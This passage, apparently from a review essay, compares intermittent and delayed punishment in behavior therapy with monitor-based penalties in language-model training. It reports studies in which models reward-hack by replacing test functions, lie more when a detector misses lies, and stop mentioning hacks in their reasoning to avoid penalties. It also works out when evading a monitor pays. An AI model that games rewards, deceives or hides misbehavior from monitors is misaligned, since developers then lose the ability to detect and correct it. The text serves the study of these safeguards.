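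Why would the same schedule work after thinning if it had failed before? Part of the answer may be arithmetic: as on Kaufman's interval schedule, rarer acts are more likely to bring the punisher. If a person injures themselves *B* times a minute at irregular moments, and the interval of *t* minutes restarts after each punisher, the share of acts punished is

share punished = 1 / (1 + *Bt*)

The table gives this share for three illustrative rates of self-injury.

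| Rate of self-injury | Share punished, 2-minute interval | Share punished, 5-minute interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times a minute | 8% | 3% |
| Once a minute | 33% | 17% |
| Once in 10 minutes | 83% | 67% |

If someone injures themselves six times a minute, a five-minute interval leaves nearly every act unpunished, but once the rate has fallen to one act in ten minutes, staff still punish two acts in three. Thinning, or gradually lengthening the interval, keeps the behavior rare, so the person may never experience punishment as very intermittent. A sudden change to a long interval is riskier because each additional act lowers the share that staff punish, which may encourage more of them.

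By the same arithmetic, failed thinning can be worse for the person than continuous punishment. At six acts a minute, a five-minute interval produces nearly 12 restraints an hour. Punishing every act produces only six an hour if it keeps the rate at one act every ten minutes. If thinning keeps the rate that low, it produces four.

Hall reports another explanation that Lerman and colleagues offered for the failures. On a fixed-interval schedule, no punisher can come for several minutes after the last one, so the restraint may have become a signal that self-injury would go unpunished for a while. The pigeons that Azrin shocked at fixed intervals in 1956 behaved this way, pecking fast early in the interval and more slowly as the next shock approached. If the explanation is right, self-injury should have been concentrated just after each restraint. Varying the interval would remove the predictable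 unpunished period, but the researchers chose fixed intervals because they thought caregivers would find them easier to track.

### Why the results conflict

Different punishers can produce different results on the same schedule. In *Continuous vs. Intermittent punishment*, Cipani, Brendlinger and colleagues (1991) treated two behaviors in a child with autism. Lemon juice suppressed one of them immediately, whether it followed every instance or one in four on average. For the other behavior they used overcorrection, in which an adult physically guides the child through corrective movements. Overcorrection suppressed the behavior immediately when it followed every instance, but took nine sessions to produce the same suppression when it followed one in four.

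Lemon juice may have been the stronger punisher, which would fit the laboratory finding that strong shocks work even when they are rare. But each punisher was used on a different behavior, so the behavior treated with overcorrection may instead have been harder to stop. The result also depends on how long one waits. In a 2002 review of punishment research and its use in treatment, Lerman and Vorndran judged the effect of occasional overcorrection not clinically significant, although Cipani and colleagues report that it eventually matched continuous overcorrection.

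Results also conflict because some treatments involve extinction that nobody planned or measured. Suppose a boy throws toys because adults rush over to him. If his teachers start giving time-out for one throw in four and stop reacting to the other three, his throwing no longer gets attention and may decline for that reason alone. Rats that got no food for pressing quit after a few shocks, even when only one press in sixteen produced a shock. A treatment that happens to remove the reward will therefore make occasional punishment look more effective than it is.

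Self-injury that does not depend on social consequences is a less favorable case for intermittent punishment. The reward may be the sensation itself, which staff usually can't withhold, so every unpunished act is still rewarded. This may be why intermittent punishment failed at first for four of Lerman and colleagues' five participants, while Clark and colleagues had more success with disruptive behavior. But the two experiments also used different schedules and mostly different punishers, which could also explain the difference in results.

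If researchers don't know what is rewarding a behavior, they can't be sure the intended punisher is unpleasant. A child who disrupts lessons to get the teacher's attention also gets it from a reprimand, so an occasional reprimand could work as an occasional reward and make the disruption more persistent. Deur and Parke's buzzer experiment showed that even an unpleasant consequence can make a behavior more persistent when the behavior is still rewarded.

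### Late reprimands and delayed time-outs

In 1990, Abramowitz and O'Leary compared immediate classroom reprimands with reprimands delayed by two minutes. Immediate reprimands worked better, but the comparison has a confound. A teacher who immediately reprimands two chatting children also ends the chat, whereas one who waits lets it run for another two minutes. The children would therefore spend less time off task with immediate reprimands even if neither kind made them less likely to start chatting again. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to record how often new episodes began as well as how long they lasted.

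Other results suggest that a punisher can still work after a delay of a minute or two. Slocum, Vollmer and Donaldson (2019), in *Effects of delayed time-out on problem behavior of preschool children*, gave delayed time-outs to four preschoolers for some combination of aggression, breaking things and breaking rules. The behavior decreased in all four, and in three it was low even when the time-out came 90 to 120 seconds late. This delay is much longer than the few seconds that weakened the effect of shock on some rats, but time-out has no measure like voltage or current that would allow a direct comparison.

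Delayed time-outs seem to work less well with pigeons than with children. When Hall introduced delays before the time-out, the birds pecked faster, and a further experiment indicated that the delay caused part of the increase. Language probably helps children, since an adult can tell them what the time-out is for. Instructions also removed the disadvantage of delay for the students in Trenholme and Baron's study.

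When the delay is longer, adults can try to remind the child of the misbehavior. For tantrums in public places, where parents often cannot act at once, Rolider and Van Houten (1985) had an adult play back an audio recording of the tantrum later, just before the punishment. In *Using Video to Bridge the Gap Between Problem Behavior*, Coppage and Meindl (2017) replayed a video of the problem behavior immediately before a time-out delayed by 15 minutes, and the combination was effective.

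A recording might help in two ways. It may show the child which of the many things they did in the past 15 minutes led to the time-out, much as a signal connected a rat's press with a later shock. Or watching the recording may be unpleasant in itself, and so add to the punishment without clarifying its cause. Replaying the misbehavior without a time-out would show whether the video is a punisher, while replaying harmless behavior before the same time-out would not fully settle which explanation is right.

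### What therapists recommend and do now

Lerman and Vorndran's advice follows most of the laboratory evidence. Therapists should punish the behavior as soon as possible, punish every instance at first, and thin the schedule only once the behavior is rare. Where they can, they should also stop the reward for the problem behavior and reward a different behavior. If punishment has to be delayed, they should connect it with the act in some way. Lerman and Vorndran also called for more research on how to make mild procedures more effective and how to phase treatment out, because there was little evidence on either.

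In practice, staff may not follow a punishment procedure closely. *Evaluating Treatment Integrity Failures during Timeout from Play* (Foreman, 2017) compared time-out carried out more and less faithfully. Problem behavior decreased in two of four students when staff followed the procedure closely, and in one student when they followed it less closely. Three of the four students did not complete the experiment, so it can't show how many mistakes staff can make before time-out stops working.

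In *Therapist Anxious Distress and Avoidance of Implementing Time-Out*, therapists said time-out was hard to use consistently and could cause too much distress for the child, the parents or themselves. Some thought it ineffective or feared it would damage their relationship with the family. A therapist who is uneasy about time-out may skip it when a child is most upset. Time-out would then be intermittent and least likely to follow the worst behavior.

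*Time-Out with Young Children*, a review for practitioners of parent-child interaction therapy, treats time-out as one part of a wider program and stresses consistency. It advises parents to give one brief warning, to say what the time-out is for, and to use the least restrictive way of getting the child there. In one study it cites, children who were warned received an average of two time-outs, compared with seven for children who were not. Some of this difference follows from the rule itself, since a child who stops after a warning avoids the time-out. But warnings are meant to reduce time-outs, by giving the child a chance to learn which behavior leads to one without experiencing so many.

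Professional rules now restrict punishment more than one might expect from the older experiments. The ethics code of the Behavior Analyst Certification Board, in force since 2022, generally requires practitioners to try less intrusive methods first, unless the treatment team judges that the risk of harm to the client outweighs the risk of the procedure. In a 2011 statement, the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI) supported planned time-out but opposed locking someone in a room unless it was part of a formal treatment plan that the person or their guardian had consented to. In 2022 it opposed electric skin shock as a treatment under any conditions.

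Hospital treatment can also start with less intrusive methods. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment of Elopement* describes inpatient children with autism who ran or wandered away from adults. Therapists rewarded them for staying close, waiting or completing tasks. They added restraint, or a time-out that blocked the child's view, only after reward-based treatment. They also came to require more for each reward. One child at first earned a token for every completed demand and later for every tenth, and another had to walk safely for up to five minutes.

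Children sometimes prefer a treatment that includes punishment to one that does not. Linton, Gomes and Donaldson (2025), in *Effects of differential reinforcement and time-out on the unsafe playground behavior*, tested rewards for periods without unsafe behavior, both alone and combined with time-out. Adding time-out did not harm the children's social interactions or reduce how much they said they enjoyed recess. When three children could choose between the two treatments and no treatment, all three chose a treatment every time, and two most often chose the one with time-out.

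## Training AI systems with penalties for detected misbehavior

Developers who train AI systems, like teachers and hospital staff, can penalize only the misbehavior they notice. The penalty is therefore intermittent, and it often comes only after the system has finished a long task. Some findings from animal research follow from arithmetic and carry over to AI systems fairly well, but findings that depend on fear, or on what an animal remembers from one trial to the next, are much less likely to carry over.

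### How a penalty changes a language model

A language model writes text one small piece (a "token") at a time, and its training determines how likely each token is. In reinforcement learning, a program has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each one. It then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1, so the first answer becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the other two barely change.

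A penalty is a number that the training program subtracts from the score when a monitor flags an answer. The monitor may be another language model that reads the answer, or a small classifier, called a probe, that reads the internal activity of the model being trained. On a functional definition, the penalty is a punisher if the flagged behavior becomes less frequent, whether or not the model finds the penalty unpleasant. The closest laboratory equivalent is a loss of points.

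A penalized answer can still become more likely, because the program compares answers with one another. For example, if the average score is 1, an answer that scores 2 after its penalty is above average. To discourage misbehavior, the penalty has to make it score lower than anything else the model might do.

### When misbehavior pays

Let *g* be the score for misbehavior that goes undetected, *p* the detection probability, *L* the penalty and *h* the average score for an honest attempt. On average, misbehavior pays when

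*g* − *pL* > *h*

Suppose that misbehavior scores 1, an honest attempt scores 0.6 on average, and the penalty for detected misbehavior is 2. Misbehavior then scores higher on average than honesty if the monitor catches less than 20% of it. If the monitor catches only 5%, the penalty has to exceed 8, which is 20 times the 0.4 advantage of misbehaving. A penalty smaller than 0.4 would be too small even if the monitor caught every case.

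Monitors also flag some honest answers by mistake. If this happens with probability *q*, honest attempts lose *qL* on average, and the penalty discourages misbehavior only when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *g* − *h*

The contingency between misbehavior and the penalty is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the probability of a penalty after misbehavior and *q* is the probability of a penalty after an honest answer. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehavior but also flags 40% of honest answers has a contingency of 0.5. It discourages misbehavior no more than a monitor that catches 50% and never flags an honest answer.

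### The luck of the batch

The condition describes averages, but the program adjusts the model after each batch of answers, and any one batch can differ from the average. If the detection probability is 0.05 and a batch contains 16 misbehaving answers, the chance that the monitor misses all of them is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%.

If the scores stay at 1 and 0.6 and the penalty rises to 10, misbehavior scores 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, which is worse than honesty. But in 44% of batches no misbehavior is detected, so it scores the full 1 and the program makes it more likely. In the other batches, at least one detection brings the average of the 16 answers below 0.4, and the program makes misbehavior less likely. Nearly half of the adjustments therefore encourage misbehavior, although the penalty is large enough on average.

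Over ten such batches, the chance that the monitor detects nothing falls to about 0.03%. Luck matters most at the start of training, when misbehavior is rare and the monitor has had few chances to catch it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, makes rare detection even less effective because it limits the effect of large penalties. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group, and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 answers score the same and the other misbehaves in a way that raises its score. If the monitor misses the misbehavior, that answer ends up about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If the monitor catches it and the penalty pushes the answer's score below the rest, the answer ends up about 3.9 standard deviations below the average, whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000.

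In such a group, the program discourages misbehavior on average only if the monitor catches more than half of it. A larger penalty cannot make up for a detection probability of 5%. Groups with several misbehaving answers are more complicated, but the division still limits the effect of a very large penalty.

### A coding task with a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model wrote solutions to 992 programming problems, of which it could solve about 20% before training. A solution scored 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for being runnable code. But the model's code could replace the function that ran the tests. Exploiting this loophole is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the intended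 task.

Each training step used 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and training lasted 400 steps. Wong and colleagues ran every condition ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacking if exploits came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half its level before training. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in hacking.

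To find out how much accuracy matters, the researchers simulated monitors that made purely random errors. They flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the answers' true labels ("hack" or "not a hack"), which made the monitors 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. The penalty for each flag was 3.0 points.

At 90% accuracy, the expected reward for hacking is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that runs, plus 3.0 if it solves the problem. The solve rate was about 35% when hacking typically began to spread, so an honest attempt earns an average of 1.55 before penalties. The monitor wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, which lowers the expected reward by 0.3, to about 1.25. Wong and colleagues give both results, and the rest of the table applies the same calculation to other accuracies.

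| Monitor accuracy | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 3.5 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 82.5% | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 |

By this calculation, the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. A monitor with 50% accuracy is useless because it lowers both rewards by 1.5 and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

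The experimental results broadly matched the arithmetic. More accurate simulated monitors led to less hacking, and the models also solved more problems after training. But real monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy. When the monitor was a probe or a language model, the trained models still hacked in most runs. Real monitors err systematically, so a model can learn which cases bring a penalty, much as Azrin's pigeons learned that pecking was safe while the key was blue.

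#### Why hard problems are the weak point

The break-even accuracy depends on how often the model can solve the problem honestly. If *s* is the solve rate and a flag costs 3.0, setting the two expected rewards equal gives

break-even accuracy = 1 − *s*/2

The break-even accuracy is 82.5% at a solve rate of 35%, 90% at the model's starting solve rate of 20%, and 100% on a problem the model never solves. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack on such an unsolved problem earns 0.8, while an honest failure earns 0.2. Since the program compares answers to the same problem, it would encourage hacking on the hardest problems even when hacking earns less than honest attempts on average.

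Easier problems reduced hacking. When Wong and colleagues used problems that the model could initially solve 49% of the time, it hacked in only 60% of unmonitored runs, and hacking took hold about 70 steps later on average. Extending these experiments by 400 steps made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

The expected-reward condition can't fully explain this, because without a monitor, hacking has the higher expected reward at any solve rate below 100%. But its advantage shrinks from 2.4 points to about 1.5 when the solve rate rises from 20% to 49%. Animals also gave up a punished response more readily when they had another way to get food.

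In a second task, the model answered patients' questions, and half of the patients suggested a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer scored 1.0, while agreeing with a wrong suggestion scored 0.5. The model learned to agree, which Wong and colleagues call suboptimal because correct answers always scored at least as well. But the model could answer the training questions correctly only about 25% of the time, while agreeing with every patient would have scored about 0.75 on average. The reward for honesty therefore depends on how often the model can answer correctly, and it may be very small for a weak model.

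#### Light and infrequent penalties

Wong and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty in the coding task and how readily the probe flagged an answer. Light penalties and infrequent ones did not reduce hacking. The model learned to hack despite the occasional penalty, without needing to exploit any weakness in the monitor first.

This is what the expected-reward condition predicts. The lightest penalty was 1.5 points, half the reward for a correct solution. Even if the probe had caught every hack, hacking would have earned 2.0 points and an honest attempt 1.55. The next table shows how often the probe flagged hacks and honest answers at three settings in tests before training. The expected rewards use the standard penalty of 3.0 and a solve rate of 35%.

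| Setting | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 13% | 1% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Standard | 51% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Sensitive | 88% | 40% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Hacking earns more reward on average than answering honestly at all three settings. The sensitive setting catches far more hacks than the standard one, but its contingency is only slightly higher (0.48 against 0.41) because it also flags many more honest answers. Doubling the penalty would make hacking less rewarding than honesty at the standard and sensitive settings, but not at the cautious one.

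Larger penalties and more frequent flags suppressed hacking better in the experiment. But when the penalty rose with the probe's score, up to a maximum of twice the reward for a correct solution, the model stopped solving problems altogether in 40% of runs. Severe shocks can similarly lead animals to avoid the whole apparatus instead of just the punished response.

A heavy penalty can work well with a good monitor. In *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3-8B could earn a passing grade by tampering with the tests. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions.

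Jiang and colleagues argue that a monitor should flag attempts to cheat whether or not they succeed. A result from Wong and colleagues supports this. They used the true labels to remove every successful hack from training, so these hacks earned neither reward nor penalty, but the model still hacked in four of ten runs. Some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and these still earned the full reward. Withholding reward from successful hacks was not enough while training still rewarded similar behavior.

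### Catching some lies

Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied the detection probability more finely in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company officer asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the deceptive answer conceals a known fault. A truthful answer scored 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

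Detection therefore costs a lie 3 points, and lying should pay only if the detector catches less than a third of lies:

2 − 3*p* > 1, so *p* < 1/3

But when Cundy and Gleave trained the model with GRPO, it lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 75% of lies. After training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model lied 8% of the time, and after training with one that caught 57%, it lied 93% of the time.

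The calculation fails mainly because it assumes that the detector misses lies at random. A detector can catch most of the lies in a test set and still miss most of those that a model produces after training. The relevant probability is that of detecting lies in the model's current behavior, and it can fall as training continues.

The rate of lying also depended on how strongly training penalized the model for moving too far from the original model, which in this case was already fairly honest. Training usually includes such a penalty, separate from the one for detected lies. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a high penalty for moving away brought lying close to zero, while a low one left the model lying about 90% of the time. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the size of this penalty made much less difference.

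With a different training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Cundy and Gleave found that lying increased gradually rather than suddenly as detection got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. When the detector caught 82% of lies, for example, the model lied 15% of the time. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and doesn't try out answers of its own, so it has little opportunity to discover which lies go undetected.

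### Penalizing only what the model mentions

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a penalty can depend on what that reasoning contains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that used such a penalty. The figures come from a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

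During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, even though hacking-related features of its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 at the end. By this rough estimate, the penalty would have quadrupled unmentioned hacks, from about 11 to 46, and reduced openly discussed ones by only a tenth, from 89 to 80.

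For the expected-reward condition, the two kinds of hack had different detection probabilities, because open hacks sometimes brought a penalty and silent ones never did. Training could therefore reduce the penalties without reducing the hacking. Similarly, Arbuckle and Lattal's shocks made the targeted pauses less common without reliably slowing their pigeons' pecking. In both cases, an observer who measured only the penalized feature would have concluded that punishment worked.

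### Frequency in animals and models

Occasional penalties are usually weaker than continuous ones for both models and animals, but for partly different reasons. If a rat stops after a certain number of shocks, punishing it less often mainly delays when it stops. For a model, more training reduces misbehavior only if the average penalty is large enough to make misbehavior less rewarding than the alternative. Otherwise, more training makes misbehavior more common.

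A monitor that checks each answer with the same probability works like a ratio schedule. Halving the misbehavior halves both the gains and the penalties, whereas on an interval schedule the penalties would not halve. If misbehaving in half of the answers yields a net gain, misbehaving in all of them yields twice the gain, so there is no reason to stop halfway. This is why models can change so abruptly. Scobie and Kaufman's instructed subjects likewise pressed either very fast or very slowly when they received money on a ratio schedule. A training penalty for moving away from the original model can produce an intermediate rate of misbehavior, as can a training method like DPO.

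Lande's pigeons pecked less even when strong shocks were very rare. A model has no equivalent of lasting fear after a single severe penalty. A penalty changes the model's probabilities by a limited amount, and GRPO limits the change further by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the pirate game, people avoided rare, severe attacks less than frequent, mild ones with the same average loss, because they had fewer attacks to learn from. GRPO could produce the same result because it discards most of the difference in penalty size. If one answer in a group of 16 misbehaves, training encourages misbehavior less when the monitor catches 40% of cases than when it catches 10%, even if the penalty at 10% is four times as large.

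Animals and models also react differently to punishers that don't depend on what they do. Shocks that came regardless of lever pressing still made rats press less. When a model is trained with random penalties, they don't favor one kind of answer over another, because on average they lower the score of every answer in the group equally. But they can slow learning by adding noise, which may be one reason Wong and colleagues' models solved fewer problems when the simulated monitors were less accurate.

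### Delay without discounting

In the experiments that used GRPO, the model was scored only after it had finished its answer. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, an answer could be 1,536 tokens long, so a penalty could come more than a thousand tokens after a hack began. An animal would probably have had great trouble connecting the penalty to the behavior after a comparable delay.

GRPO avoids part of the problem of delay by giving every token in an answer the same credit or blame, so a penalty at the end affects the first token as much as the last. Other reinforcement learning methods discount later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 500 steps later has less than 1% of its original effect. Developers can choose the discount or leave it out, whereas experimenters can't choose how much a rat discounts delayed punishment.

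A delay between an answer and its penalty does not change the penalty's effect on the model. A training program could score an answer a week after the model wrote it and make the same adjustment, because it has a complete record of the answer. Adults try to achieve something similar when they replay a video of a child's misbehavior before a delayed time-out. But if a user discovers misbehavior months after training has ended, no penalty will follow unless developers collect the case and train the model on it.

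Training can still link the punisher to the wrong thing, which is the other problem with delay. If a hack takes up 20 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, GRPO also penalizes the other 980. Most of this extra penalty cancels out over many answers, because harmless code also appears in answers that no monitor flags. But it doesn't cancel out for harmless features that usually accompany hacks, so training may suppress them too, much as a rat shocked for pressing a lever may come to fear the whole box.

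### Does misbehavior return when penalties stop?

Whether misbehavior can return depends first on whether the model is still learning. A rat keeps learning after the shocks end, so it can discover that pressing the lever is safe again. Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, and unpunished misbehavior after that point doesn't make further misbehavior more likely. Misbehavior can recover as it does in animals only if developers remove the monitor and keep training the model.

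In their main experiments, neither Wong and colleagues nor Cundy and Gleave removed a penalty partway through training. Their results therefore don't show whether misbehavior returns once the penalty stops, or whether it returns more slowly after occasional penalties than after consistent ones, as punished responses did in some experiments with pigeons and rats.

A model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) may resume misbehaving sooner after penalties stop than an animal would. An animal with a history of occasional shocks needs a long run of safe responses to notice that the shocks have stopped. GRPO compares each answer only with others in its group and keeps no running estimate of how often penalties occur. Once the monitor is gone, the first hack that scores above its group's average becomes more likely, regardless of earlier penalties. A method that learns to predict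 scores might take longer to adjust, because its predictions would at first still reflect the old penalties.

The model also has to produce a hack before training can reward it. A run as long as Wong and colleagues' involves about 102,000 answers. If earlier penalties had reduced hacking to one answer in a million, the chance of any hack in the whole run would be about 10%. At one in 10,000, about ten hacks would be likely. Occasional penalties will often leave more hacking than continuous ones, so hacking should return sooner after occasional penalties. In this respect, a model trained with continuous penalties would resemble the rat that has stopped pressing the lever and so never finds out that it is safe.

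A fair test would train two sets of models to the same low rate of hacking, one with a penalty for every hack and the other with larger penalties for half of them. Researchers would then remove the monitor and count how many answers each set gave before hacking returned. If the rates were not matched first, researchers could not tell whether a difference came from the penalty schedule or from how much hacking remained when the monitor was removed.

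### Do weak penalties make later ones less effective?

Occasional shocks can make rats more resistant to continuous shock later, which Amsel attributed to fear and Capaldi to the memory of the previous trial. Neither explanation applies directly to the models in these experiments. The input for each new answer doesn't include the model's earlier answers or their scores, so it contains no record of a recent penalty.

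Weak penalties could still cause trouble later by letting hacking become a habit. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same problem, so if all 16 answers are hacks and receive the same penalty, it learns nothing from them. If 99% of a model's answers are hacks by the time developers introduce a perfect monitor, only about 15% of groups will contain at least one honest answer (1 − 0.99¹⁶). If 99.9% are hacks, fewer than 2% of groups will.

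Such a model would at first respond slowly to the new penalties, but so would a model that hacked just as often and had never been penalized. The slow response would therefore differ from the resistance Banks found in rats, which depended on the rats having been shocked earlier while running for food.

In one run, Wong and colleagues penalized the model using the probe at a very sensitive setting. The model never began to hack, so every penalty was a false alarm. On a fixed set of hacks, the same probe detected 89% before training but only 48% afterwards. This suggests that if the model had started hacking later, it would have been penalized about half as often as the developers expected.

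The rats kept running even though every run brought a shock, whereas the model's training had made future detection less likely. The result comes from a single training run, and because the penalties were false alarms, it doesn't show what weak penalties for real hacks would do.

Wong and colleagues did not follow weak penalties with strong ones, and neither did Cundy and Gleave in their main experiments. To test whether weak penalties make models resistant to later strong ones, researchers could train some models with light, occasional penalties and others with none until both groups hacked equally often, then penalize every hack heavily. If the first group took longer to stop even though the monitor caught the same share of hacks in both, the weak penalties would have made the models more resistant. If the difference disappeared once detection was equal, the weak penalties would only have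 made the monitor worse at catching hacks.
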